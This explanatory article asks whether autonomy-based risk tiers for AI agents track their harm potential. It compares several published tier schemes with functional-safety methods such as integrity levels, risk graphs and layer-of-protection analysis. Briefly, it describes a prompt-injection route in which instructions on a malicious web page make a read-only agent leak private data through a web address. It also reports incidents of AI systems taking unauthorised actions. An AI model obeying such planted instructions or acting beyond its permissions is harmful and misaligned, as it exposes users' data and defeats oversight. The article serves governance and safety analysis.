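# Do autonomy-based risk tiers for AI agents track actual harm potential?

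## What is an autonomy tier, and what would it mean for it to track harm?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Companies, researchers and regulators have proposed sorting agents into autonomy tiers, which are classes defined wholly or mainly by how far an agent acts without a human. Higher tiers carry stricter duties or controls. This approach is based on the assumption that an agent acting alone is more dangerous than one supervised by a person.

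An office might run two agents. One reads the staff calendar and emails everybody a reminder an hour before each meeting, without anyone reviewing the emails first. The other maintains the production database, which holds the company's live order and invoice records. It drafts each change and waits for an engineer to approve it. The reminder agent belongs in the higher tier on autonomy alone, but most people would worry more about the database agent.

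Both rankings are defensible. The database agent would be far more dangerous without the engineer's approval. A more exact comparison requires separating several things that people tend to group under the word "autonomy".

### Agent, autonomy, capability, access, environment

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes a language model that directs its own process and tool use. Requiring independence in the definition makes it awkward to grade agents by independence. The database agent can do nothing without a signature, so it might not count as an agent, and the comparison would lose the case that makes it interesting. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025),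 in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, more broadly define an agent as any software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment. This definition allows autonomy to vary from almost none to a great deal.

**Autonomy** is the degree to which an agent decides and acts without human direction or approval. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", but their user may be another AI. An agent that consults a second AI before every step therefore has low autonomy by their definition, but high autonomy by the human-centred one if no person is watching either AI. The human-centred definition suits a question about harm better, since the second AI may well miss what the agent missed.

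Autonomy is a property of a deployment, so the same model can sit in several tiers. Feng and colleagues show this by comparing five levels of autonomy for one computer-using model, with the same tools (such as web browsing and code execution) and the same ordinary computer. At every level, the request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the lowest level, the person does the research while the agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code. At the middle level, the agent plans and carries out the work but stops to ask which literature to pursue. At the highest level, the person only watches. A developer therefore can't assign a tier to a model alone, because a customer can change the tier by switching off an approval prompt.

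Usage data point the same way, if indirectly. Anthropic looked at the longest stretches for which its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and it rose smoothly across the releases of new models. Had autonomy depended on the model alone, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product all played a part. (A long run is not the same thing as an unsupervised one, so this is evidence about autonomy only at one remove.)

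**Capability** is what the underlying model can do when it tries, whatever its permissions. People often confuse it with autonomy, and some of the measures in use encourage this. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), a paper on rating agents by inspecting their code, reviews earlier approaches, including one that grades autonomy by how long a task would take a human, from minutes to months. That mostly measures capability, because an agent able to do a month's work may still have to ask before each step. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, compare this to ordinary employment, where a person may be able to do a job and still need sign-off. They describe a data engineering agent in use at the company that they rated as highly capable and deliberately held to a lower level of permitted autonomy.

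**Access** covers the data, tools, credentials and permissions an agent holds. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only call a calculator. It has high autonomy but very little access. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars.

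**Environment** is what the agent acts on and what acts on it: untrusted content, other agents, and the people its actions affect. It also includes whether anyone can undo those actions, which matters a lot. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's change to a source-control repository as reversible, because the repository keeps the earlier version, but not commands to an industrial chemical process.

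### Harm potential

The **harm potential** of a deployed agent is its expected harm together with the worst harm it could plausibly cause. Expected harm is a weighted sum. If the agent can cause harms of sizes $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and causes each of them on average $n_1, n_2, \dots$ times a year, then

$$\text{expected harm per year} = \sum_i n_i h_i .$$

Some invented figures show how the parts interact. Suppose the database agent proposes 200 changes a year, one in fifty would do $500,000 of damage, and the engineer catches nineteen of every twenty bad ones. Of the four bad changes proposed each year, 0.2 get through on average, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. Suppose the reminder agent sends 10,000 emails a year, gets one in a hundred wrong, and each mistake wastes $10 of somebody's time. Its expected harm is $1,000 a year. Without the engineer, all four bad changes would go through,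 and the database agent's expected harm would rise to $2 million a year.

The calculation supports both intuitions about the two agents. With everything else fixed, removing the human multiplied the expected harm by twenty. Yet the supervised agent's expected harm was still a hundred times that of the unsupervised one, because of what it could reach and how much damage a mistake there would do. Whether autonomy tiers work in practice depends a good deal on how much real agents differ in access and potential damage compared with how much they differ in supervision, which an invented example can't establish.

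A measure of harm needs to include the worst plausible harm as well as the average, because the average can hide it. An agent that loses $1,000 every year and an agent with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected harm, but hardly anyone would regulate them alike.

### Where graded autonomy came from

The idea of a scale of autonomy came from work on undersea vehicles, long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of depth, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could handle one-off jobs on the seabed by itself, so the practical problem was how to divide the work between the operator and a computer. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale ran from a person doing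 essentially everything to a computer doing everything and deciding whether to tell the person. Engineers who later refined the approach allowed one system to have different levels for different functions, and they weighed the consequences of a wrong action separately when choosing a level.

The best-known descendant is the set of driving levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document from a standards body for vehicle engineers. There are six, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), and the difference between them lies in who performs which part of the driving:

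- At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
- At Level 4, within its conditions, no one need be ready.

The level applies to the feature in use at the time. One car may offer cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4.

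According to SAE International, the manufacturer assigns a driving feature's automation level based on what it designed the feature to do, and no test can conclusively verify that level. Under the taxonomy, a person asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car still has the role of standing ready to take over. The levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different arrangements without ranking their merit, and they imply no judgement about performance. SAE therefore considers it wrong to call a feature unsafe because it turned out to be Level 3 and not Level 4. The conditions in which a feature operates, such as its speed, roads and weather, are a separate axis, and a proper description needs both. Without the second axis, a single level can include very different systems. For example, a shuttle on an enclosed airport track and a car that drives itself along a motorway are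 both Level 4.

Both scales describe "who does what", a phrase from John Lee, one of several human-factors specialists quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Lee thought that adding other perspectives might do more good than fine-tuning this one. In the same collection of comments, Sheridan doubted that dividing functions between people and machines could ever become a science. These doubts concern the scales as guides to design, which was their original purpose. Neither scale came with an argument for using it to measure danger as well. When Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels to AI agents, they kept an agent's power to affect its environment on a separate scale.

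### Why regulators and firms want tiers

The case for some kind of tier is strong. Agents differ so much that a single standard would be either too strict for the reminder agent or too lax for the database agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make this argument for grading autonomy in particular. They argue that without gradations, rules create either needless barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight.

Tiers also commit people in advance. *Risk Tiers*, a 2025 memo by Caputo, Campos and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes tiers as categories of expected harm, each with mitigations fixed beforehand. A company then has to decide what it would find unacceptable before it has a finished product to sell, and outsiders can see what level of risk they are being asked to accept. Autonomy tiers, however, sort systems by one suspected cause of harm rather than by harm itself,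 in the hope that the two correspond.

Tiers use autonomy as a substitute for harm mostly because harm is hard to estimate. The nuclear and aviation industries quantify the likelihood and severity of accidents, and Caputo and colleagues would like AI developers to do the same where they can. They concede that for some AI risks the error bars are unacceptably large. The estimate also depends on who uses a system and where, which the developer may not know. Autonomy is easier to assess. An auditor can often tell from an agent's settings whether it needs approval before it acts, and can record the answer in a line. Zheng and colleagues value this simplicity because lawyers and risk staff have to apply the levels alongside engineers, and people apply an overcomplicated framework inconsistently or ignore it.

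Using autonomy as a proxy for harm has some basis. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that more autonomy means less frequent or weaker oversight. An error that nobody is positioned to catch will usually have wider effects. But they oppose full autonomy unless, among other conditions, the agent's effect on the world is wholly contained. If containment can make full autonomy tolerable, then the danger of a given level of autonomy depends on facts that the level leaves out.

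### Three tests

"Tracking harm" could mean several things, and a set of tiers might manage one of them while failing at another. Three tests separate them.

The **ordering test** is whether agents in a higher tier usually have more harm potential than agents in a lower one. A single exception, such as the two office agents, isn't enough to fail a set of tiers, because every rough measure gets some pairs wrong. But if one agent is drawn at random from each of two tiers, the one from the higher tier should be more dangerous clearly more than half the time. A set of tiers fails if the top is full of agents that send reminders or do calculations while the bottom is full of agents that alter live databases once a person clicks "approve".

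The **spread test** is whether harm potential varies little within a tier compared with the difference between tiers. Write $H$ for an agent's harm potential, reduced to a single score, and $T$ for its tier. The total variation then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(H) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[H \mid T]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(H \mid T)\big].$$

The first part is the variation between tier averages, and the second is the variation among agents in the same tier. Tiers pass when the first part makes up most of the total. A logarithmic harm score makes sense here because harms range from a few dollars to billions, and one catastrophic agent would otherwise dominate the result. A tier fails if it holds both the unattended reminder agent and an unattended agent that issues commands to a chemical plant, because any duty that suits one will be badly wrong for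 the other. Tiers can pass the ordering test and still fail this one. They might then help a regulator decide where to send inspectors first, but they would be a poor basis for deciding what each agent's owner must do.

The **repeatability test** is whether different assessors put the same agent in the same tier. Zheng and colleagues make this a design requirement because approvals and accountability may depend on the tier. A tier system could fail the test if one assessor reads the engineer's approval step and rates the database agent as closely supervised, while a second, who has watched the engineer approve forty changes in a minute, rates it as nearly autonomous. Repeatability does not show that a tier is related to harm, since sorting agents alphabetically would also be repeatable. But without it, an agent's tier and the duties that come with it depend partly on who did the assessing.

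## How do current schemes turn autonomy into a tier?

To sort agents by autonomy, an assessor needs something observable. Most current schemes base the tier on what the user or supervisor still does while the agent works. Others base it on which decisions the developer has left to the model. The same agent can rank near the top under one approach and near the bottom under the other.

### Levels based on what the person does

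Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. They also list the controls a product must offer at each level, so an assessor can check whether the product has them.

| Level and role | What the user does | What the product must offer | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help with parts of it | User-managed planning; the agent acts only when the user asks or approves | Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant |
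| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Handover of control in both directions, and a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser |
| 3. Consultant | Supplies preferences and expertise when the agent asks | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, which writes research reports |
| 4. Approver | Signs off consequential actions and clears obstacles | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | Devin, a software engineering agent |
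| 5. Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager, which plays Minecraft |

A collaborator can edit the agent's work directly, while a consultant has to send a message and wait for the agent to respond. The difference between a consultant (Level 3) and an approver (Level 4) is smaller. When writing up research, a Level 3 agent might ask what sort of report the user wants, while a Level 4 agent picks a bulleted summary and asks the user to confirm.

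The chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has sketched a similar scale and invited comments on it. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, separates six levels by what a person authorises:

- Level 0: nothing, because the AI only gives information and people take every action.
- Level 1: each action.
- Level 2: a plan or batch of actions, which the agent then carries out.
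- Level 3: a set of boundaries, such as expenses up to $1,000. The agent comes back only when a case falls outside them.
- Level 4: a broad area of work, in which people watch for anomalies and step in when something looks wrong.
- Level 5: little beyond overall strategy, since the agent sets its own goals.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew on Feng and colleagues' roles in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every action, work alongside the agent and approve significant steps, approve only critical steps such as deleting a database, or just observe. IMDA also considers the agent's instructions, so an agent told to follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement, even under the same supervision.

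The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a simpler division in interim guidance published on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the division as between agents that only suggest, agents that act with a person approving each step, and agents that act entirely alone. The NCSC's terms are human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop.

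The office database agent from the earlier example shows how much a scheme's wording matters. Because an engineer approves every change it drafts, it sits at Reavis's Level 1 and at the lowest of IMDA's four degrees. On Feng and colleagues' scale, its level depends on who plans the work. The agent is at Level 1 if the engineer decides what the database needs and asks for it, but at Level 4 if the agent decides and the engineer only approves. The changes and approvals could be identical in both cases.

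### Levels based on what the model controls

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that the developer wrote. At the third, it chooses which ready-made functions to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it also decides whether to carry on or stop. The highest level is the "fully autonomous agent", which writes and runs new code.

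A developer can read these levels off the source code, but human approval doesn't affect them. Taken literally, they put every coding agent at the top, including one that asks before it runs anything. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues narrow the top level to systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude some coding agents. The office reminder agent would be at the bottom if a timer triggers its emails and the model only writes their text. Feng and colleagues' scale puts the same agent at the top because people only watch it.

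Some scales combine features. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have six levels, which depend both on how many tasks the agent can do alone and on how closely its principal, the person or group it acts for, has to stay involved:

- No autonomy: the system acts only as the principal dictates.
- Restricted: it automates a single task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- Partial: it automates a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time.
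- Intermediate: it does most tasks alone and relies on the principal for critical decisions.
- High: it does everything alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them.
- Full: it does everything without oversight.

An agent that does one small job with no oversight, like the reminder agent, fits both "restricted" and "full". The four-step scheme from Amazon's cloud business similarly grades access together with autonomy. Its lowest step, according to Huang in *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, requires both read-only operations and a human to start them.

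### What follows from a level

Reavis attaches the most detailed requirements to each level. A Level 1 agent might need only the business owner's approval and a yearly review. Level 2 might add approval from a manager and the security team, and Level 3 from a formal review board. For Level 4, an executive would have to accept the risk in writing, and the company would need continuous monitoring, a kill switch and perhaps weekly reviews. Reavis does not think any company should deploy Level 5 today, because the controls it would need don't exist. The scheme deliberately requires teams that want more autonomy to persuade more senior people.

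Reavis takes SAE International's levels of driving automation as a precedent for duties that grow with autonomy. But SAE does not treat the levels as a ranking, so Reavis's use of them needs its own justification.

Before deploying an agentic AI system, organisations should assess how much autonomy it needs and what could go wrong, according to NCSC advice reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also advises stronger controls for agents that act more freely. This guidance is interim, and the NCSC is preparing a formal version to replace it.

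Mitchell and colleagues say developers should not build agents at the top level. For agents at lower levels, they recommend reliable ways for people to override them and methods for verifying that they stay within their limits.

Feng and colleagues propose an **autonomy certificate**, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. A government institute, a nonprofit or a company could issue it. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so a developer who gave the agent a new database tool would have to renew it.

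The certificate would mainly help people decide what to examine in an agent. Feng and colleagues suggest that testers should concentrate on long-term planning at Levels 4 and 5, and on whether the agent asks for help at the right moments at Levels 2 and 3. A developer could use an autonomy case as part of an argument that an agent is safe, but the case is not such an argument by itself. For example, evidence that an agent always consults an expert before acting might support a claim that it is safe for certain high-stakes work.

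Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an **assisted evaluation**. Testers choose a set of tasks and a pass mark, then run the agent with no human help. If it passes, it is a Level 5 agent. If it fails, they run it again with a person who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on down the levels until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. Working through all the levels takes five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

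This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, but a regulator would want to know the agent's harm potential, which depends on how much help it gets in use. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 92% with advice, which puts it at Level 3. If the product has no approval prompts, a customer can leave it running alone, and it will fail at four tasks in ten with nobody checking. A certificate that capped the agent at Level 3 would solve this problem if someone enforced it. The level also depends on the choice of tasks and pass mark, because easier tasks or a lower pass mark would make the same agent look more autonomous.

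### Which risks grow with autonomy?

Imposing stricter duties at higher levels of autonomy makes sense only if risk rises with autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues make the most systematic attempt to show that it does. They collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and identified fourteen values that agents might serve or damage. They then considered how greater autonomy would affect each value.

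| What happens to the risk as autonomy increases | Values |
|---|---|
| It grows | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
| It is present at every level, and grows | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
| It grows alongside benefits | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |
| Some is present at every level, and autonomy brings both risks and benefits | Equity, sustainability |

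Language models state falsehoods at every level of autonomy, but the risk grows as autonomy increases. A falsehood can make a system that picks a tool choose the wrong one, and in an agent that takes many steps, it can also corrupt everything that comes afterwards. Autonomy's effect on efficiency also depends on accuracy, because an accurate agent saves more time the more it does alone, while an inaccurate one creates interconnected errors that somebody has to find and fix.

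Nine of the fourteen risks simply grow, and Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people increase with autonomy. Their analysis is a structured argument rather than a measurement. It gives the direction of each change but not its size, so a small rise in one risk counts as much as a large rise in another. The increase is also doubtful for one of the nine, humanlikeness (the risk that people grow too attached to a machine or trust it too much), because the explanation given is that even the simplest systems carry this risk. Mitchell and colleagues leave it out of their summary of the risks that grow.

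Several of the examples also depend on access at least as much as on autonomy. In the flexibility example, an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. In the privacy example, an agent with access to phone conversations and social media might publish something intimate. Both agents would be much less worrying without that access, however autonomous they were. The security argument fits the autonomy scale better. At the four lower levels, the developer controls the code available to the agent and can, for instance, block communication with outsiders, whereas an agent that writes and runs its own code might open a breach the developer didn't foresee.

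### Schemes in which autonomy is one factor among several

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate autonomy from other sources of danger by rating an agent on four dimensions: autonomy; efficacy, its power to affect its environment; goal complexity, which ranges from pursuing a single simple aim to generating new goals without limit; and generality, the breadth of work it can do. Each system they rate, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo or Waymo's driverless cars, gets a profile of four ratings.

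Efficacy has the most direct link to harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's efficacy by how much it can change and where it acts, which may be in a simulation, in the world through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. An agent with comprehensive control of a simulation gets a 3 out of 5, the same as an agent with tightly limited powers over physical objects. Comprehensive control in the physical world gets a 5, and they reserve the most rigorous oversight for it. They offer these ratings as rough guidance that needs refining for each sector.

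An agent that can only observe gets a 0 everywhere, but this rule is easy to misapply. Heaton points out that an agent with read-only permissions can still leak private data if it can also open web pages, because instructions on a malicious page can make it put the data into the next web address it visits. Such an agent can do more than observe, even if its settings describe it as observation-only.

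Reavis also says that autonomy doesn't determine risk by itself, since a Level 3 agent that takes easily reversible actions is very different from one that makes payments. An existing Cloud Security Alliance method scores autonomy alongside how critical the system is, what permissions it has and how far damage could spread. Reavis suggests a grid in which the controls depend on both the autonomy level and the type of action. For payments, the controls could be approval of each transaction at Level 1, batch limits at Level 2, and caps on amounts and restrictions on suppliers at Level 3.

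The NCSC likewise has a second scale, for network access. According to Heaton, it runs from unrestricted internet access to approved destinations only, then to the AI model's own service only, and finally to no outside access. A company could therefore reduce what an agent could do wrong without changing its autonomy.

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely something is to go wrong and how bad the result would be. It lists autonomy only among the factors affecting likelihood, on the grounds that an agent with more freedom is less predictable. Task complexity, exposure to outside systems, reliance on outside suppliers and the complexity of the overall system also affect likelihood. The factors affecting severity include access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions.

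One of IMDA's case studies turns the usual order around. Dayos, a business software company, wanted an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The scores determined how much autonomy the agent received:

- For 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent works without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
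- For 30%, such as repairing faulty connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix.
- For 10%, such as security changes, the agent does nothing.

Dayos assigns requests to tiers by harm, and the tier determines how much autonomy the agent gets. Ranking the same requests by autonomy would put password resets at the top and security changes at the bottom.

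### The case for autonomy tiers

Despite these qualifications, the argument for grading autonomy remains substantial. A company that removes a human check loses a chance to stop harm, whatever its cause. A person might notice that the agent has misread its instructions, invented a fact or obeyed a malicious web page. A list of forbidden actions, by contrast, covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated.

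Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the value of a human check with a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, but people compared the different warning systems and found that there was no attack. The incident shows how valuable it can be for a person to catch a single error, though it can't show how often people catch such errors.

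Longer gaps between checks also give mistakes time to accumulate. If each step has a probability $e$ of a serious error, independently of the others, and a person looks only after every $k$ steps, then the chance that something has already gone wrong by the time they look is

$$1 - (1 - e)^k .$$

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one error before a person checks is 1% when they check every step and about 40% when they check every fifty. Later steps may also build on the first mistake. In IMDA's example, an agent invents a stock figure, which leads to orders that are far too large or too small elsewhere in the supply chain. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that the risks increase as autonomy grows.

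The practical advantages of autonomy levels are just as important. An assessor can judge much of an agent's autonomy from its design, before the agent has caused any accidents. The levels also give boards, insurers and regulators a common language, which Reavis thinks they now lack.

Developers can also choose how much autonomy to give an agent. Feng and colleagues stress this because much of the industry treats autonomy as an automatic result of better models. A developer may have no quick way to make a model more truthful, but can add an approval step. A rule based on autonomy therefore regulates something developers control and gives them an obvious way to qualify for lighter duties.

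Even rough tiers would let a regulator start work years before anyone has good statistics on the harm that agents cause.

### What the case takes for granted

A human check is real only if the person sees the action in time, understands it, and is able and willing to refuse it. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at the approver level, and IMDA warns that people who continuously review an agent's work may get tired or trust the agent too much.

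An approval step also depends on the approver wanting to prevent harm, so it offers no protection against a user who gave the agent a harmful task. Feng and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a company's safety rules treat an agent that can earn money alone as more dangerous than one that needs permission. If the permission is a single click from a willing user, the two agents pose much the same risk.

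A human check can prevent a harm only if the harm has to pass through it. An agent that asks before changing a file may already have leaked the file while reading it. At any level of autonomy, an agent can give users false information, and people who rely on it can gradually lose skills.

Autonomy tiers track harm only if capability, access and environment stay fairly constant or become more dangerous as autonomy rises. There is some reason to expect them to become less dangerous instead. Feng and colleagues recommend Level 1 for high-stakes expert work and Level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, and Dayos divided its IT requests in a similar way. If most developers are this careful, the most autonomous agents will tend to do the safest work.

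An agent also needs a single, fixed level. Reavis is unsure that it would have one, because the same agent might warrant Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others, or might drop to a lower level during a security incident. Reavis also leaves open what an audit would involve and what evidence would establish the level.

Sorting agents by their permissions would have the same practical advantages as sorting them by autonomy. An assessor can inspect an agent's permissions as easily as its approval steps, and a developer can restrict them just as easily. Sorting agents by autonomy therefore assumes that supervision matters more than access.

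## How does functional safety assign integrity levels, and where does autonomy enter?

Engineers were weighing human supervision alongside other risk factors long before AI agents existed. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with control and protection systems whose failure could cause harm, such as a valve that shuts off gas when the pressure climbs or the electronics that control a car's brakes. Engineers assign each safety function an **integrity level**, which sets how dependable the function must be. Oil, gas and chemical plants use the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Machine builders use the performance level (PL), from a to e, and carmakers use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The last level on each scale is the strictest.

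### One function, one hazard

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a particular function that guards against a particular hazard, not to a whole product. In *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004) give figures for a fairly typical offshore gas platform with 300 functions to assess. Of these, 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1, and one needed SIL 2. A single level for the whole platform would have been far too strict for almost every function or too lax for the one that needed SIL 2.

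Some functions, such as a car's airbag, act only rarely. For these, the SIL limits the average probability that the function fails when needed. The inverse of that probability, called the risk reduction factor, is how many times rarer the function makes the accident.

| SIL | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
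| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Other functions, such as steering, run continuously. Their SIL limits how often they may fail, and SIL 1 corresponds to about one failure every 10 to 100 years.

The same equipment can therefore have two levels at once. Foord and colleagues take a function that fails once in 50 years on average and protects against two hazards. The first hazard arises 25 times a year, so an accident follows soon after any failure. What matters is the failure rate, and once in 50 years is SIL 1. The second hazard arises only once in ten years. By then the first hazard has been testing the function every 0.04 years, and on average a failure stays hidden for half that time. The probability that the function is broken when the second hazard arises is

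$$\frac{0.04}{2 \times 50} = 4 \times 10^{-4},$$

which is SIL 3.

Similarly, an approval step on an AI agent may reliably stop a harmful deletion but do nothing about a leak.

### Risk graphs

The simplest way to choose a level is a **risk graph**, a decision tree that branches on each answer about the hazard. *From risks to requirements* (Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues, 2015) describes the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems. The assessor decides whether the injury would be slight or irreversible, whether people are exposed seldom or often, and whether they could avoid the harm once something went wrong.

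| Injury | Avoidable, seldom exposed | Avoidable, often exposed | Hardly avoidable, seldom exposed | Hardly avoidable, often exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | a | b | b | c |
| Irreversible | c | d | d | e |

A light curtain on a metal press stops the machine when a hand crosses the beam. The press could crush a hand, workers feed it all day, and it closes too fast for anyone to pull back, so the light curtain needs PL e. If the press closed slowly enough for workers to escape, PL d would be enough. If it closed just as fast but could only bruise a finger, the light curtain would need PL c. Severity changes the required level by two steps, while exposure and avoidability change it by one each.

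Avoidability is the closest thing in this graph to human oversight. Torres-Echeverria's *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination* summarises an example from the American process-industry standard. An assessor can count a hazard as avoidable only if something alerts the operator that the safety system has failed, there is a separate way to shut the process down or for everyone to escape, and the operator has more than an hour or is certain to have enough time. Many approval prompts for AI agents would fail the first condition because they look the same whether the agent is proposing a good change or a disastrous one, so nothing alerts the approver to pay closer attention.

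### Controllability in cars

The car standard has a factor that resembles autonomy more closely. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), part of the ISO 26262 series, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers first define the item they are assessing, then identify the hazardous events it could cause, and then classify each event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1 (light and moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
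- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and describes how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- **Controllability** runs from C1 (simply controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), and describes whether the people involved could still prevent the harm.

Each scale also has a zero, and a zero on any of them means that ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. The table that Malm and colleagues reproduce gives the same results as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only QM.

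The following table shows the results when controllability is at its worst value, C3:

| Severity | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | A | B | C | D |

A failure that nobody could control can receive any result, from no special requirement to the strictest level. It needs nothing special if it causes light injuries in rare situations. A failure that drivers can easily control still needs ASIL B if it threatens lives and the situation is common. Improving controllability from C3 to C1 lowers the result by two levels at most.

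Controllability also differs from autonomy because it concerns what people would manage to do, whereas SAE International's driving levels record the driver's assigned role, which stays the same even if the driver falls asleep. ISO 25119, a related standard for farm and forestry machines, quantifies controllability. According to Malm and colleagues, its C1 means that fewer than one person in 100 would fail to control the situation, and that even distracted operators would almost always avoid the harm. At C2 fewer than one in ten would fail, and at C3 the average operator generally can't avoid the harm.

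Conversely, a car with very little autonomy can fail in a way its driver cannot control. If the steering suddenly locks hard to one side on a motorway, even a driver with both hands on the wheel may be unable to prevent a crash.

The engineer in the office example, who misses one bad database change in twenty, would rate roughly C2 on the farm-machinery scale. An engineer who approves forty changes in a minute might well rate C3. Both engineers have the same role, so most schemes would put their agents in the same autonomy tier.

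### Layer of protection analysis

Risk graphs are quick, and some companies use them to screen many functions before studying the important ones more closely. For the closer study, many process companies prefer **layer of protection analysis** (LOPA), which multiplies event frequencies by failure probabilities to find the required integrity level.

LOPA starts from hazards that an earlier study identified. For each hazard, the assessors estimate how often the initiating event happens. They multiply this by the probability that each existing layer of protection fails, and by "conditional modifiers", such as the chance that anyone is nearby. The result is how often the accident would happen without the safety function under review. Dividing it by the frequency the company will tolerate gives the risk reduction the function has to provide.

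Suppose a valve on a gas line sticks open once every ten years, and the resulting explosion could kill a worker. Somebody is near enough to be hurt 20% of the time. A separate control loop fails to correct the pressure one time in ten, and an operator responding to an alarm also fails one time in ten. The frequency is then

$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 2 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per year},$$

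or 2 in 10,000. If the company tolerates one such death in a million years, it needs a further 200-fold reduction:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{-4}}{1 \times 10^{-6}} = 200.$$

An automatic shutdown system would therefore have to fail no more than once in 200 times it was needed, which falls in the SIL 2 range.

The operator is one of the factors in this multiplication. Without the alarm and the person who responds to it, the accident would happen ten times as often, and the shutdown system would need a 2,000-fold reduction, which raises the requirement by one level to SIL 3. But low severity can remove the requirement altogether. In an example scheme from Foord and colleagues, a hazard that could cause at most one serious injury has no specific target frequency, so it would create no SIL requirement with or without the operator.

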